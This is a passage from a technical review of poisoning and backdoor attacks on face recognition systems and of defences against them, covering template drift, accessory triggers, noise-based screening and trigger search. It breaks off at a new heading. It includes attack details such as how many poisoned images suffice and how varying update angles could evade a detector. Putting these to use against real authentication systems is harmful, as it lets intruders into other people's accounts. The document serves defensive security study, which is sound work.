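For each network, they compared a new face with the average of the template, the nearest stored image, or the boundary of a one-class support vector machine. They also tried two weightings, a flat one that treated every image equally and an S-shaped curve that gave recent images more weight. They counted an attack as successful if the system accepted at least half of the attacker's undisguised images. The table shows the range across the three networks.

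| Comparison rule | Weighting | After 1 poisoned image | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Flat | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Average | Favours recent | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Nearest image | Flat | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Nearest image | Favours recent | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Support vector machine | Flat | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| Support vector machine | Favours recent | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

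The nearest-image rule fails so quickly because one poisoned image at the edge of the accepted region extends that region by the full distance *r*. Under this rule, the FaceNet threshold was 0.901, so a typical stranger is about 1.6*r* from the owner. One well-placed image can therefore extend the region far enough to include the stranger.

On clean templates, the average rule had equal error rates of 0.9%, 2.2% and 1.3% for FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, lower than the nearest-image rule's 1.3%, 3.0% and 1.9%. An operator might still prefer the nearest-image rule for people who look very different with and without glasses, since an average of the two appearances may represent neither well. Storing a separate template for each appearance, and adding each one only after the user enters a PIN, would meet the same need and give an attacker fewer opportunities.

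The support vector machine was more vulnerable than the average early in the attack. This is consistent with its tendency to give unusual images more weight, which a higher error tolerance ν would limit. It also accepted slightly more strangers as the attack continued, perhaps because a simple boundary had to widen to include the poisoned images.

Favouring recent images helps a template keep up with a changing face, but it also helps the attacker. In the weighting that Lovisotto and colleagues used, the newest image counts about 148 times as much as the oldest. If the images are spread evenly along the weighting curve, the first image added to a template of 10 has 18% of the total weight, double its share under flat weighting. After ten additions, the new images have 87% of the weight, compared with 50% under flat weighting. The support vector machine was an exception after ten images, when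 favouring recent images lowered the attacker's success rate.

Lovisotto and colleagues' attack left false reject rates almost unchanged. In an earlier attack by Biggio's group, the system refused more than 40% of the owner's images after five poisoned ones and over 90% after ten. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the earlier system having a smaller enrolment set and discarding old images. Keeping the owner's old images therefore slows the attack and preserves the owner's access, but it also gives the owner less reason to suspect an attack.

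### When the attacker doesn't know the network

Lovisotto and colleagues also tested disguises designed on one network against another. For this test, they added a second version of FaceNet, trained on different faces. After ten poisoned images, 5% to 30% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 77% to 100% when the attacker knew the network. Even between the two versions of FaceNet, only 9% to 27% succeeded.

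In 85% of pairs, these attacks failed before changing the template because the attacker never produced a disguise that the system accepted. In another 2%, the system accepted some disguises but too few for the attack to succeed. The acceptance decision therefore provides most of the protection, and an attack usually succeeds once the system starts accepting poisoned images.

A limit on failed attempts, such as Face ID's limit of five, would interrupt an attacker who has to guess. It would rarely stop an attacker who knows the network, because Lovisotto and colleagues' method for choosing disguises got at least 79% of them accepted. If failures were independent, five in a row would happen about once in 2,400 tries.

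These experiments probably overestimate the risk to some products. Lovisotto and colleagues added the coloured glasses to photographs by computer, so the disguises did not have to work when printed or pass a liveness check. Face ID also uses infrared and depth, which coloured patterns on a frame may not affect in the same way. On the other hand, the attacker had only one photograph of the victim and could alter only the area around the eyes.

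### Limiting drift and watching for refusals

An operator can also look for signs of poisoning in the updates. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, *Adversarial biometric recognition* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2015) proposed a method that limits drift. The system draws a sphere around the current template. If several updates in a row quickly move the average outside it, the system discards them and restores the previous average.

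For instance, if a system with 10 enrolled images allowed the average to move 0.3*r* in ten updates, a straight-line attack would exceed the limit on its fourth image, while ten genuine updates in unrelated directions would stay within it. But Lovisotto and colleagues found that pictures of a person with a moustache lie close together in the embedding space, so someone who grows one could also trigger the limit. They also point out that Biggio's group did not measure how many genuine updates the method would discard.

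Limiting how far the average can move gives little protection under the nearest-image rule. Two poisoned images move the average of 10 images by only 0.17*r*, but by then the attacker acceptance rate is above 90%.

Kloft and Laskov proposed monitoring false rejects instead. The system periodically tests the template on a separate set of genuine examples and stops updating it if too many are rejected. They proved that this puts an upper limit on how far an attacker can move the average, and confirmed it in tests on real web traffic.

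This monitoring works if moving the template towards the attacker also moves it away from the owner. In Biggio and colleagues' 2012 experiment with *n* held at 10, it would have detected the attack by the tenth poisoned image but probably not by the fifth, when the attacker already got in 10% to 20% of the time. It would have missed the attack by Lovisotto and colleagues, which barely changed the false reject rate. Lovisotto and colleagues object that a login system has no separate set of the owner's images. An operator could reserve some enrolment photographs for this, but with five, the measured rate can change only in steps of 20 percentage points.

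### Comparing the direction of consecutive updates

Lovisotto and colleagues proposed a third detector, based on the idea that poisoned images all pull the template towards the attacker's face, while genuine updates vary more in direction. If *c* is the owner's current average and *x*ᵢ is the embedding of update *i*, the direction of that update is

Δᵢ = *c* − *x*ᵢ.

The detector then calculates the cosine of the angle between each update and the one before it:

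cos θᵢ₊₁ = (Δᵢ · Δᵢ₊₁) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δᵢ₊₁‖).

A value of 1 means that both updates lie in the same direction from the average, and 0 means they are at right angles. If the value is above a chosen threshold, the system treats both updates as poisoned and removes them.

Genuine images can also share a direction, so the team built difficult test cases from about 1.13 million genuine updates. Each sequence contained images of one person with something in common, such as glasses, facial hair, a similar head angle or an age within the same three-year span. The team compared these with sequences of poisoned images under the average rule with flat weighting. The equal error rates below are for single comparisons. The last column, which is not in the paper, multiplies them by 20 to estimate false alarms in a month with 20 updates.

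| What the genuine images share | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | False alarms in 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 0.9–1.4 |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% | 1.0–1.5 |
| Head angle | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% | 0.8–1.3 |
| Glasses or sunglasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% | 2.3–2.9 |
| All sequences together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% | 1.1–1.6 |

Glasses cause the most trouble, probably because the training data included fewer people in sunglasses and the networks never learned to ignore them. The threshold also depends on the network. Applying a threshold chosen on VGG16 to ResNet-50 raised one of the two error rates to 13.9%, so an operator who changes the network should set the threshold again.

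With the threshold at the equal error rate, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks by the second poisoned image. At that point, the system accepted less than 6% of the attacker's undisguised images. This detection rate is higher than the table suggests, because two poisoned images allow only one comparison, and the detector should miss 5% to 8% of such comparisons. The paper does not explain the difference, but the first two images of an attack may be more alike than later ones.

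The result does not make the nearest-image rule safe. Between 38% and 61% of attacks on that rule had succeeded after one poisoned image, when the detector had no second poisoned image to compare. Repeated logins by the attacker without a disguise could then trigger an alarm, but only after the attacker had got in.

### What a genuine user would notice

If errors were independent, between 67% and 81% of users with 20 updates a month would trigger at least one false alarm in that time. A service with a million such users would have between 1.1 and 1.6 million false alarms a month. Even if attackers targeted 100 of those users, almost all of the alarms would be false, and there would be too many to investigate.

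The true number could be higher or lower. The test sequences grouped similar images together, which makes false alarms more likely than in a random mix. But someone who unlocks a phone at the same desk every morning also produces very similar images, perhaps more similar than the photographs in a public collection.

The system could respond to an alarm by accepting the login but leaving the image out of the template, so the owner would lose one or two updates a month without noticing. This works less well for someone with new glasses, because the updates most likely to trigger an alarm are the ones needed to record their new appearance. Asking for a PIN before saving a suspicious update would let that person's template adapt, but would add two or three PIN entries a month.

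The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.4% per comparison to limit each user to one false alarm a year. Lovisotto and colleagues do not report how many attacks the detector would catch at that setting. The system could instead wait for two alarms in a row. If errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms to between about 0.7 and 1.5 a year, but a person with new glasses would probably get several in a row. Waiting would also let the attacker get a third image into the template. Under the average rule with flat weighting, 9% to 20% of attacks succeed by then.

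### Slower attacks and changes of direction

An attacker who knows about the angle check could wait for the owner to log in between poisoned images. If the system added the owner's image each time, no two consecutive updates would both be poisoned. In the FaceNet example with 10 enrolled images, the attacker would need at least 13 poisoned images instead of 7, because the owner's images keep pulling the average back. The attacker would also need access to the device at least 13 separate times, which may be a greater obstacle than the extra images.

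The system could compare each update with the previous ten instead of only the last one. At the same threshold, this would flag between 43% and 56% of genuine updates if the errors were independent. To reduce these false alarms, the operator would have to require much stronger evidence before flagging an update, and the system would then miss more attacks.

An attacker might also evade the check by varying the direction of the updates. If each poisoned image pulls at 45° to the direction of the attacker's face, and the sideways parts of the pulls are at right angles to each other, the cosine between consecutive updates falls to 0.5. Each image still moves the average 71% as far towards the attacker's face as a direct pull would, so the attack in the FaceNet example would need at least 11 images. At 60°, the cosine falls to 0.25 and the minimum rises to 17 images. Producing such precise embeddings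 with a physical disguise would be difficult, since even the original attack needed more control over them than ordinary impersonation does.

Lovisotto and colleagues did not test their detector against either of these attacks, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. *From Detection to Correction*, a 2025 paper on backdoors in face recognition, deals with triggers such as make-up in the recognition network's training data, which is a different problem.

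A limit on drift from the original enrolment would be harder to evade with gradual changes than a limit on drift from the current template. Under the average rule, the attacker in the FaceNet example has to move the average about 0.47*r*. A permanent limit of 0.3*r* from the enrolment average would block that attack regardless of its speed or the angles between updates. Genuine users would also reach the limit as they aged or changed their appearance, and would then have to enrol again under the same checks as the first time. An operator would need to measure how often that happens before choosing the limit, because users who have to enrol again every few months get little benefit from automatic updates.

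## Training the recognition network on data that may be poisoned

A backdoor in the shared recognition network can affect users whose own photographs are all genuine. An operator who trains the network, or can influence how a supplier trains it, can screen the training images or limit how much the network learns from any small group of them. Two screening methods designed for faces caught nearly all the poisoned images in their developers' tests, but neither set of tests included an attacker who knew about the defence. Training methods that work well despite accidental labelling mistakes may not work against deliberate ones.

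### How a network learns to separate people

Each training image carries a label that identifies the person in it. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its embeddings fit these labels. The triplet loss, used to train FaceNet, takes three embeddings at a time: an anchor *a*, another image *p* of the same person, and an image *n* of someone else. The loss is

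max(0, ‖*a* − *p*‖² − ‖*a* − *n*‖² + *m*).

The margin *m* is the minimum gap that training is meant to create between the two squared distances. If the squared distances to *p* and *n* are 0.5 and 0.6 and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.1. Training then pulls *p* closer and pushes *n* away until the gap reaches 0.2, after which this triplet has no further effect.

Angular-margin losses, such as ArcFace, compare each image with a learned centre for every person in the training set. The embeddings and centres all have length 1, so the angle θⱼ between an image and the centre of person *j* shows how well they match. For an image labelled as person *y*, the loss is

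−log [exp(*s* cos(θ*ᵧ* + *m*)) / (exp(*s* cos(θ*ᵧ* + *m*)) + Σ exp(*s* cos θⱼ))],

where the sum runs over everyone except *y*, and *s* sets how sharply the loss responds to small differences. ArcFace usually sets *m* to 0.5 radians, or about 29°. An image 40° from its own centre therefore counts as if it were 69° away, and its loss stays high unless every other centre is clearly further off than that. After training, the operator discards the centres and keeps the part of the network that computes embeddings.

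### How a few mislabelled images plant a backdoor

Suppose the training set contains pictures of many different people in the same purple sunglasses, all labelled as the victim. The faces have little in common, so the network can most easily reduce the loss by associating the sunglasses with the victim. It still learns what the victim normally looks like from the victim's genuine pictures, so ordinary recognition barely changes.

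Poisoned images can also have a disproportionate effect on training, because the loss responds most to images whose labels the network considers unlikely. Training on an image pushes up the score for its label with a strength proportional to 1 − *P*, where *P* is the probability that the network currently gives that label. This strength is 0.01 for a well-learned image with *P* = 99%, and 0.99 for a new poisoned image with *P* = 1%. Five such poisoned images therefore push as hard as 495 well-learned ones, until the network has learned them too.

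The five poisoned images that Chen and colleagues added to about 600,000 also made up a much larger share of the victim's pictures than of the whole set. The set covered 1,283 people, with about 470 images each, so five images were about 1% of an average victim's pictures. Training was balanced by drawing 90 images of each person on every pass through the data, so about one poisoned image would appear on each pass, and more than 400 over all 450 passes. With 57 poisoned images, the number they used for sunglasses, the share would be about 11% for an average victim and over a third for someone with only 100 pictures. An operator who balances the data in this way should check the share of doubtful images for each person, because their share of the whole set is not very informative.

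In all ten repeats, five poisoned images were enough to make the network always recognise one chosen photograph, and slightly noisy copies of it, as the victim. Accuracy on ordinary images was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a clean network. Because this backdoor covered only near-copies of a single picture, it is less useful to someone standing in front of a camera than the sunglasses backdoor, which worked on many faces.

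Chen and colleagues tried two simple checks on the training data, and both failed. Counting the images of each person did not reveal the poisoning, because the counts already varied widely in the clean data. Removing the 5% of images furthest from the average image removed no poisoned images.

### From edited pictures to real accessories

Most of the sunglasses in that experiment were added digitally to existing photographs. To test real ones, the team photographed five friends from five angles, each wearing a pair of sunglasses and then a pair of reading glasses. They tested each friend on a network never trained on that person's face. With the sunglasses, two of the five reached 100% success after 40 poisoned images, while the others stayed below 100% even after 200. The reading glasses worked less well, but after 80 poisoned images every friend could get in from at least one angle. Other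 glasses never activated the backdoor, so a tester who tries on a few pairs is unlikely to find it.

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test with 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. Each volunteer posed with seven everyday objects, and the team fine-tuned three face networks on training sets in which a quarter of the images were poisoned. The table gives the range across the three networks. The clean networks were 99–100% accurate.

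| Object | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 96–100% | 90–98% |
| Sunglasses | 94–100% | 99–100% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 95–99% | 90–99% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 95–99% | 90–99% |
| White tape | 81–98% | 94–98% |
| Bandana | 98–99% | 94–100% |
| Earrings | 58–85% | 63–92% |

Some of these backdoors lowered accuracy by up to ten percentage points, which an operator might notice. The sunglasses backdoor lowered it by one point at most. Earrings were the least effective trigger because the networks rely mainly on the centre of the face. Cropping training images more tightly might therefore exclude some triggers, but not glasses.

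Wenger and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to poison 15% to 25% of the training data, a much larger share than the tiny one in the earlier study. But their training sets had only about 430 clean images, so those shares come to between 76 and 143 poisoned images, not far from Chen's 57. Around a hundred images were enough in both studies, so a large training set offers less protection than the percentages suggest.

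Later work has made the poisoned images harder to spot. *MakeupAttack* (2024) uses a style of make-up as the trigger, and its attacker needs only to query the network and add images to the training data. *Wicked Oddities* considers an attacker who supplies pictures of only one person and knows nothing about the network or the other people in the training set. The attack is more successful when the attacker carefully chooses which of those pictures to alter. All the pictures are correctly labelled, so checking that each one shows the person named on its label would not catch the attack.

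An attacker who controls the training itself, as a dishonest supplier would, can do better still. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), backdoors triggered by a single accessory worked 99.19% of the time on average, in networks that were 98.34% accurate on ordinary faces. Another version required both a hat and a bow tie, and only 12 of the 32 images in each training batch were clean. Screening by an honest data team would not stop such an attacker.

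### Networks that handle people they have never seen

Nearly all of these experiments used networks that choose from a fixed list of people. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) point out in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that most practical systems are open-set, meaning they must also handle people who were not in the training data. The operator of such a system has discarded the list of names, so a trigger has to move the embedding itself.

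Attacks on fixed-list networks do not transfer easily to open-set recognition. In supplementary experiments, Voth (2025) planted backdoors by the usual classifier method and then used the networks for open-set recognition. The networks made so many errors on ordinary faces that nobody would be likely to deploy them, and the backdoor worked well only at loose thresholds that also let in many strangers. However, attackers can design the poisoning for open-set networks instead, and networks trained with large-margin losses such as ArcFace have since proved vulnerable to backdoors.

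### Adding noise to suspected images

Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues (2022), in *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition*, propose a defence called BA-BAM that keeps suspicious images but blurs their details with random noise. It has four steps:

1. A detector, trained on equal numbers of clean and deliberately poisoned images, flags the suspicious images in the training set.
2. The software averages all the images that carry the same person's label and measures how far each flagged image is from that average.
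3. It adds random noise to the flagged images, with more noise for those further from the average.
4. The recognition network trains on the noisy images together with the untouched ones.

The defence was tested on Labeled Faces in the Wild, against poisoned images that look like ordinary photographs to a person but are processed by the network like the attacker's face with a patch on it. Without the defence, the attack succeeded every time. With the best noise setting, it succeeded at most 20% of the time, and accuracy fell by at most 2.4%. Adding noise to all of the victim's pictures stopped the attack completely but reduced accuracy to 50% in a test with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing.

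The remaining 20% may not be due to the backdoor, because even networks trained on clean data misidentified 21% to 31% of the attacker's ordinary pictures as the victim. The defence seems to have removed most or all of the backdoor's effect, but the networks were far too inaccurate for authentication. In the noise experiment, the team also added the noise by hand to images they already knew were poisoned. The detector was more than 99% accurate in separate tests, so using it to find the poisoned images should make little difference, as long as the attacker poisons images in the way it was trained to recognise.

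The choice of network had an even larger effect than the noise. The team deliberately tested BA-BAM on AlexNet, an old design and the most vulnerable of the four they tried. The same attack succeeded only 5.6% of the time on a fully trained ResNet, which was also slightly more accurate than AlexNet. An attacker who tailored the poisoned images to ResNet might do better, so an operator should not attribute the low success rate to the design alone.

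Zelenkova and colleagues prefer noise to deletion because deleting images from a small set reduces accuracy. In a set of millions, deletion would probably be safer. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the clean images, the operator would still keep 99%, and would not have to rely on noise to destroy the pattern. A false alarm is also much less of a problem here than at enrolment, because no user has to do anything about it.

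### Asking vision-language models to find triggers

TrueBiometric, the defence in *From Detection to Correction*, checks each image with five vision-language models, which can describe pictures in words. It prompts them to look for stickers, unnatural make-up, accessories that seem digitally inserted, and odd textures. If at least three models flag the image as suspicious, the system treats it as poisoned. This method does not need a detector trained on examples of poisoning.

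The team tested 100 images from each of three collections, two of faces and one of general objects. The vote caught all 37 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 8 of the 263 clean ones. Because only 27 of the poisoned images were faces, the true share of poisoned faces that the vote misses could still be as high as about 10%. The individual models varied widely. On one of the face collections, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48% of the clean images and missed three of the ten poisoned ones, while GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on either face collection. GPT-4.1 alone therefore did better on faces than the vote in this test.

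The second stage tries to repair the flagged images. It starts from an image *x* with label *y*, and repeatedly makes a small change to every pixel in the direction that makes a clean classifier more confident of that label:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ − α sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)).

Here *L* is the classifier's loss and α is the size of each step. After each step, the software limits the total change to any pixel. It sets this limit 5% above the largest change that any flagged image needed in a trial run.

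After 200 steps, the clean classifier gave the correct label to every poisoned image, which the paper counts as a 100% recovery rate. But nearly any image can be altered until a classifier gives it a chosen label, which is how attackers fool classifiers. So the result does not establish that the trigger has gone, or that a network trained on the repaired images would have no backdoor. The changes were also quite large, with the most altered pixel in each Labeled Faces in the Wild image changing by a third of the full brightness range on average.

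The repair would also be difficult to use in practice. It needs a classifier trained on clean data, but the paper supposes that the operator has no verified clean data. The repair also needs the correct label for each image. If an attacker has labelled their own picture as the victim, the procedure will push the picture closer to the victim. Deleting the flagged images would avoid both problems and keep the detection step, which is the more useful half of the method.

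| | BA-BAM | TrueBiometric |
|---|---|---|
| How it finds poisoned images | A detector trained on known poisoning | A vote among five vision-language models |
| Detection in tests | More than 99% accurate | 37 of 37 caught, 8 of 263 clean images flagged |
| Attack success without the defence | 100% | Not reported |
| Attack success with the defence | At most 20% | Not reported |
| Accuracy lost | At most 2.4% | Close to zero, according to the paper |
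| Adaptive attacker tested | No | No |

Screening a training set of 3.3 million images with five models would take 16.5 million queries. It would also flag about 114,000 clean images, based on the false alarm rate of 6 in 173 measured on faces. The operator would have to send images of people's faces to several outside companies or run comparable models itself.

An adaptive attacker could choose a trigger that doesn't look suspicious. Real sunglasses in a photograph are not digitally inserted, and a model that flagged all sunglasses would flag many innocent people. Wenger and colleagues found a similar problem with two older screening methods, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures. Both rely on poisoned images producing unusual activity inside the network, but poisoned images that used real objects as triggers did not differ enough from clean ones.

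### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Collections of celebrity pictures from the web contain many wrong labels without any attacker being involved. Sub-centre ArcFace, a variant developed for such collections, gives each person several centres instead of one, often three. An image has to be close only to the nearest of them:

θ*ᵧ* = min(θ*ᵧ*₁, θ*ᵧ*₂, …, θ*ᵧₖ*).

Most of a person's genuine images gather around one main centre, while mislabelled ones tend to gather around the others, so they no longer pull the main centre towards the wrong face. Once the groups are clear, the operator can delete the images far from the main centre and retrain the network.

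Allowing each identity more than one centre during training could weaken some backdoors. If 57 pictures of people in purple sunglasses cluster around a second centre, training does less to pull their embeddings towards those of the victim's ordinary face. An attacker's login would then produce an embedding far from the victim's template. Deleting the second group and retraining would remove the poisoned images altogether.

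Deleting the smaller groups of a person's images should work much less well against correctly labelled images that an attacker has subtly altered, because those look like the victim and may fall into the main group. An attacker could also try to draw the groups together by adding ordinary pictures of the victim in the same sunglasses as in the mislabelled images. Even without such an attack, deletion may remove genuine pictures of people in profile, in poor light or at a different age.

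The evidence for this loss comes from data with accidental errors, which are usually scattered across many people and have no common pattern. Poisoned images share a pattern and are concentrated on one victim, so better accuracy on a messy web collection does not show that the network resists a backdoor. An operator would have to plant one to test that.

### Regularisation, early stopping and frozen layers

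Stronger regularisation can reduce the harm from poisoning in small classifiers, but a large face network has far more capacity to memorise exceptions. Chen and colleagues' network fitted 99.94% of its training images, so it had evidently learned almost all the unusual ones too. Regularisation strong enough to prevent that would also make it harder to learn genuine faces that are rare in the data.

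Early stopping ends training when accuracy on separate images stops improving. It works fairly well against scattered labelling errors, because a network usually learns common patterns first and memorises individual exceptions later. But a trigger is a common pattern among the poisoned images. Chen and colleagues kept the version of the network that was most accurate on test images, which is a mild form of early stopping, and their backdoors still worked.

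Wenger and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets how far the network changes at each step. At every rate where the network learned the ordinary faces, it also learned the backdoor. The loss on clean images fell in much the same way with and without poisoning, so an operator watching the training would have seen nothing unusual. The team also flipped, rotated and shifted the training images, a common way to improve accuracy. This did not prevent the backdoors, presumably because the accessory stays in the picture.

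An operator might instead take a network trained on trusted data, freeze most of its layers so that they no longer change, and use the doubtful images only to train the rest. The results of this approach are mixed:

- When Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a trusted face network, an attacker needed 230 images instead of 57 for the purple sunglasses to work more than 90% of the time. Five images were still enough for the single-photograph backdoor, and the real glasses worked about as well as before.
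- When Zelenkova and colleagues froze layers trained on general objects, the attack became more successful. On ResNet it rose from 5.6% to 44.8%, and on another network, Inception, from 13.2% to 76.4%.
- Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that altered photographs caused an error rate of at least 93% when only a final linear layer was trained, compared with 73–77% when the whole network was.

The last two results may occur because a simple final layer can do little to correct a misleading embedding. Freezing a network guarantees that new images cannot change the embeddings, which is valuable for an operator who trusts the original training data, but it does not protect anything the operator trains on top.

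Making a network more robust to disguises may increase the risk from poisoning. Zelenkova and colleagues cite work by Weng and others, who found that networks trained to resist altered inputs (adversarial training) were more vulnerable to backdoors planted with wrong labels. An operator who adopts adversarial training should therefore repeat the poisoning tests afterwards.

### Clipped and noisy gradients

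A more direct way to limit a few images is to cap the effect of each one. At every training step, the software calculates a gradient for each image, which is the direction and size of the change that would reduce that image's loss. Gradient clipping replaces a gradient *g* with

*g* × min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖),

so that no image can contribute more than *C*. In the earlier example, a poisoned image pushed 99 times as hard as a well-learned one. With a cap of 0.05, it would push only five times as hard.

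Clipping gradients slows the learning of a backdoor but may not prevent it, because the poisoned images still move the network's weights in the same direction on every pass. It also slows the learning of difficult genuine images, which have large gradients too. With a triplet loss, the operator also has to count how often each image is used, because one image can contribute gradients through many triplets.

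Adding random noise to the clipped gradients makes it possible to prove a limit on how much poisoned images can affect training. Under the strictest form of differential privacy, adding or removing one image changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where a smaller ε requires more noise. For *k* images, the limit is *e*^(*k*ε). Suppose that ε is 0.1, a very strict setting, and that a certain backdoor would appear by chance in 0.1% of training runs. Five poisoned images could raise that to at most 0.17%. For 57 images the limit is 30%, so the guarantee is weak against the number of images that an accessory backdoor seems to need.

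BA-BAM uses calibrated noise, as differential privacy does, but it lacks differential privacy's guarantee because it adds noise only to the images that its detector flags.

Other methods with proven guarantees also have drawbacks. Zelenkova and colleagues describe one, RAB, which trains many networks on noisy copies of the data and combines their outputs. It reduced accuracy by 6% to 16%, and on a network for handwritten digits it cut attack success only to about 50%. Training many networks on millions of faces would also be expensive.

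Limiting each contributor to a few pictures of any one person would complement all of these methods, because an attacker would have to compromise several contributors to reach 50 or 100. Unlike clipping, this limit doesn't make the network worse at learning unusual faces, but it requires a record of who supplied each image.

### Fawkes and LowKey

Some people poison training data to protect their own privacy. The tools Fawkes (July 2020) and LowKey (January 2021) make small changes to photographs before their owners post them online. If a company collects the altered pictures and trains a recognition model on them, the model should learn misleading features and fail to recognise the same person in an unaltered picture, such as one from a security camera. Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021.

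Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both programs on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, one person altered all of their training pictures. With an ordinary network, the error rate was between 55% and 77% for the people who altered their pictures and 8% for everyone else.

The team then defeated the programs in three ways. For robust training, they ran the programs on pictures of 265 other celebrities and trained the network to give the altered and unaltered versions the same name. The error rate for protected people fell to the average for everyone. They also trained a detector on pictures of 25 people, and it identified altered pictures of 20 others with 99.8% precision and recall, so it missed about one altered picture in 500.

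The third way was to wait for a newer network. MagFace, published in March 2021, resisted even the updated Fawkes released a month later. LowKey still fooled MagFace, but it did not fool a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that the team had adapted to faces. Switching to a newer program did not restore people's protection, because their old pictures were still online. When half of a person's pictures had the original Fawkes alterations and half had the updated ones, a network that the update had been designed to fool had an error rate of only 6%. A single unaltered picture could also greatly reduce the protection.

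MagFace combined with a more robust network was at least as accurate as MagFace alone. MagFace ran first, and the more robust network ran only when MagFace was unsure, which happened with fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures.

### Why moving second helps less against a fresh attack

In these experiments, the company training the network could respond last, because it could study the programs and train the network to resist them. An operator defending a login system is in a weaker position, even though the attacker must also supply the images before the network is trained.

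Fawkes and LowKey differ from backdoors mainly in that they are public, so anyone can run them on thousands of pictures to create examples for a detector or for robust training. A backdoor's trigger is secret, so the operator has no examples to train on. Detectors trained on one kind of alteration can miss another. A detector trained on Fawkes caught 99.8% of pictures altered by LowKey, but one trained on LowKey caught only 43.9% of those altered by Fawkes. BA-BAM's detector was trained on a single method of poisoning, so it could have the same weakness.

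The operator also can't easily tell whether a defence against a backdoor has worked, because a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. A company that fails to recognise Fawkes users, by contrast, can measure the errors and try again. Someone with a backdoor may need only one successful login, and the victim's genuine pictures in the training set do not undo the attack, whereas a Fawkes user has to alter nearly every picture and defeat every network that anyone may build for years.

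A company collecting photographs can wait a year for a better network and lose little, but a bank has to accept or reject today's logins with the network it has. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that attackers have the advantage when they can alter their appearance after the defender has committed to a system. A backdoor attacker partly has this advantage because they choose when to use the trigger and on whose face.

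An operator that keeps the training images and a record of their sources can respond if a trigger is discovered later, by searching for the images that contain it, deleting them and retraining. But a retrained network produces different embeddings, so the operator would have to rebuild every user's template. If it had not kept the enrolment photographs, it would have to ask all its users to enrol again.

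## Checking a finished network and the components around it

An operator who buys a finished recognition network usually can't screen the images that trained it, but can still inspect the network, compare it with another one, or test the complete login system with likely triggers. None of the methods below can certify that a face network has no backdoor. The most practical one runs two networks and flags faces on which they disagree. In its developers' tests, it caught at least 87% of triggered images at a setting that also flagged one genuine image in 20.

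### Why methods built for classifiers fit poorly

The best-known detection methods are designed for classifiers, which sort images into a fixed list of classes. For each class, Neural Cleanse, for instance, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign any image to that class. A backdoor acts as a shortcut to one class, so the pattern for that class should be unusually small.

The recognition network in a login system has no such list, because its users enrol after training. An operator could instead search for a pattern that moves faces towards each stored template, but this would only find a backdoor that works for anyone wearing the trigger. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) points out that some backdoors also require one particular attacker's face. Checking every pair of attacker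 and victim among 10,000 people would take almost 100 million searches instead of 10,000, and the real attacker might not be one of those people.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for training images that cause unusual activity inside the network, so they need both the training set and access to the inside of the network. If the supplier only returns embeddings over the internet, the operator can't use Neural Cleanse either. Unnervik and colleagues compared ten earlier detection methods and found that none had been evaluated on networks that handle new people.

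### Searching for accessories that act as triggers

*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* extends the idea behind Neural Cleanse to objects that a person could wear. For each class *t*, the method has four steps:

1. Find a pattern *v* that makes the network assign clean photographs to *t* when the software adds it to them.
2. Compare *v* with pictures of 50 accessories, such as hats and sunglasses, and find the position and size at which each accessory resembles it most.
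3. Paste each accessory onto clean photographs at that position, and rank the accessories by how often the network then answers *t*.
4. Flag the network if the best accessory succeeds more than 80% of the time for any class.

The pattern in the first step minimises the average, over clean photographs *x*, of

*L*(*f*(*x* + *v*), *t*) + λ₁TV(*v*) + λ₂‖*v*‖₁.

Here *L* is the loss of the network *f* when the target output is *t*. TV(*v*) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours patches of even colour, which look more like real objects. The last term keeps the pattern small, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight these two terms.

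The team trained 50 networks, each with a backdoor triggered by one accessory. The 50 candidates resembled the attacker's accessories but were never identical to them. For 74% of the networks, an accessory of the right type and colour was among the top five, compared with 56% for a search that pasted every candidate in many positions. After the team added 101 unrelated objects to the candidates, the figures were 68% and 38%.

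For ten networks that responded only to two accessories worn together, the method identified the correct accessories in 20% of cases, but the accessories it suggested still fooled these networks 89% of the time on average. A tester may therefore be able to expose a backdoor with a close substitute for the real trigger.

Deciding whether a network had a backdoor was harder. In a test on ten clean and ten poisoned networks, the paper reports a detection rate of 94% and a false alarm rate of 50%. Ten networks cannot give a rate of 94%, so that figure must be based on a count of something else. At these rates, if one in 100 supplied networks had a backdoor, only about one alarm in 54 would be correct.

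The paper suggests that the false alarms come from accidental weaknesses in the network. A clean network might treat a red hat as a sign of one person, and an operator would want to know that. But the alarm would not show whether the supplier was dishonest.

All these networks assigned each face to someone on a fixed list. For a login system, an operator could instead search for an accessory that brings different people's embeddings close together, since any trigger that works for everyone has to do this. The team did not test this search.

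### Comparing a network's weights with clean ones

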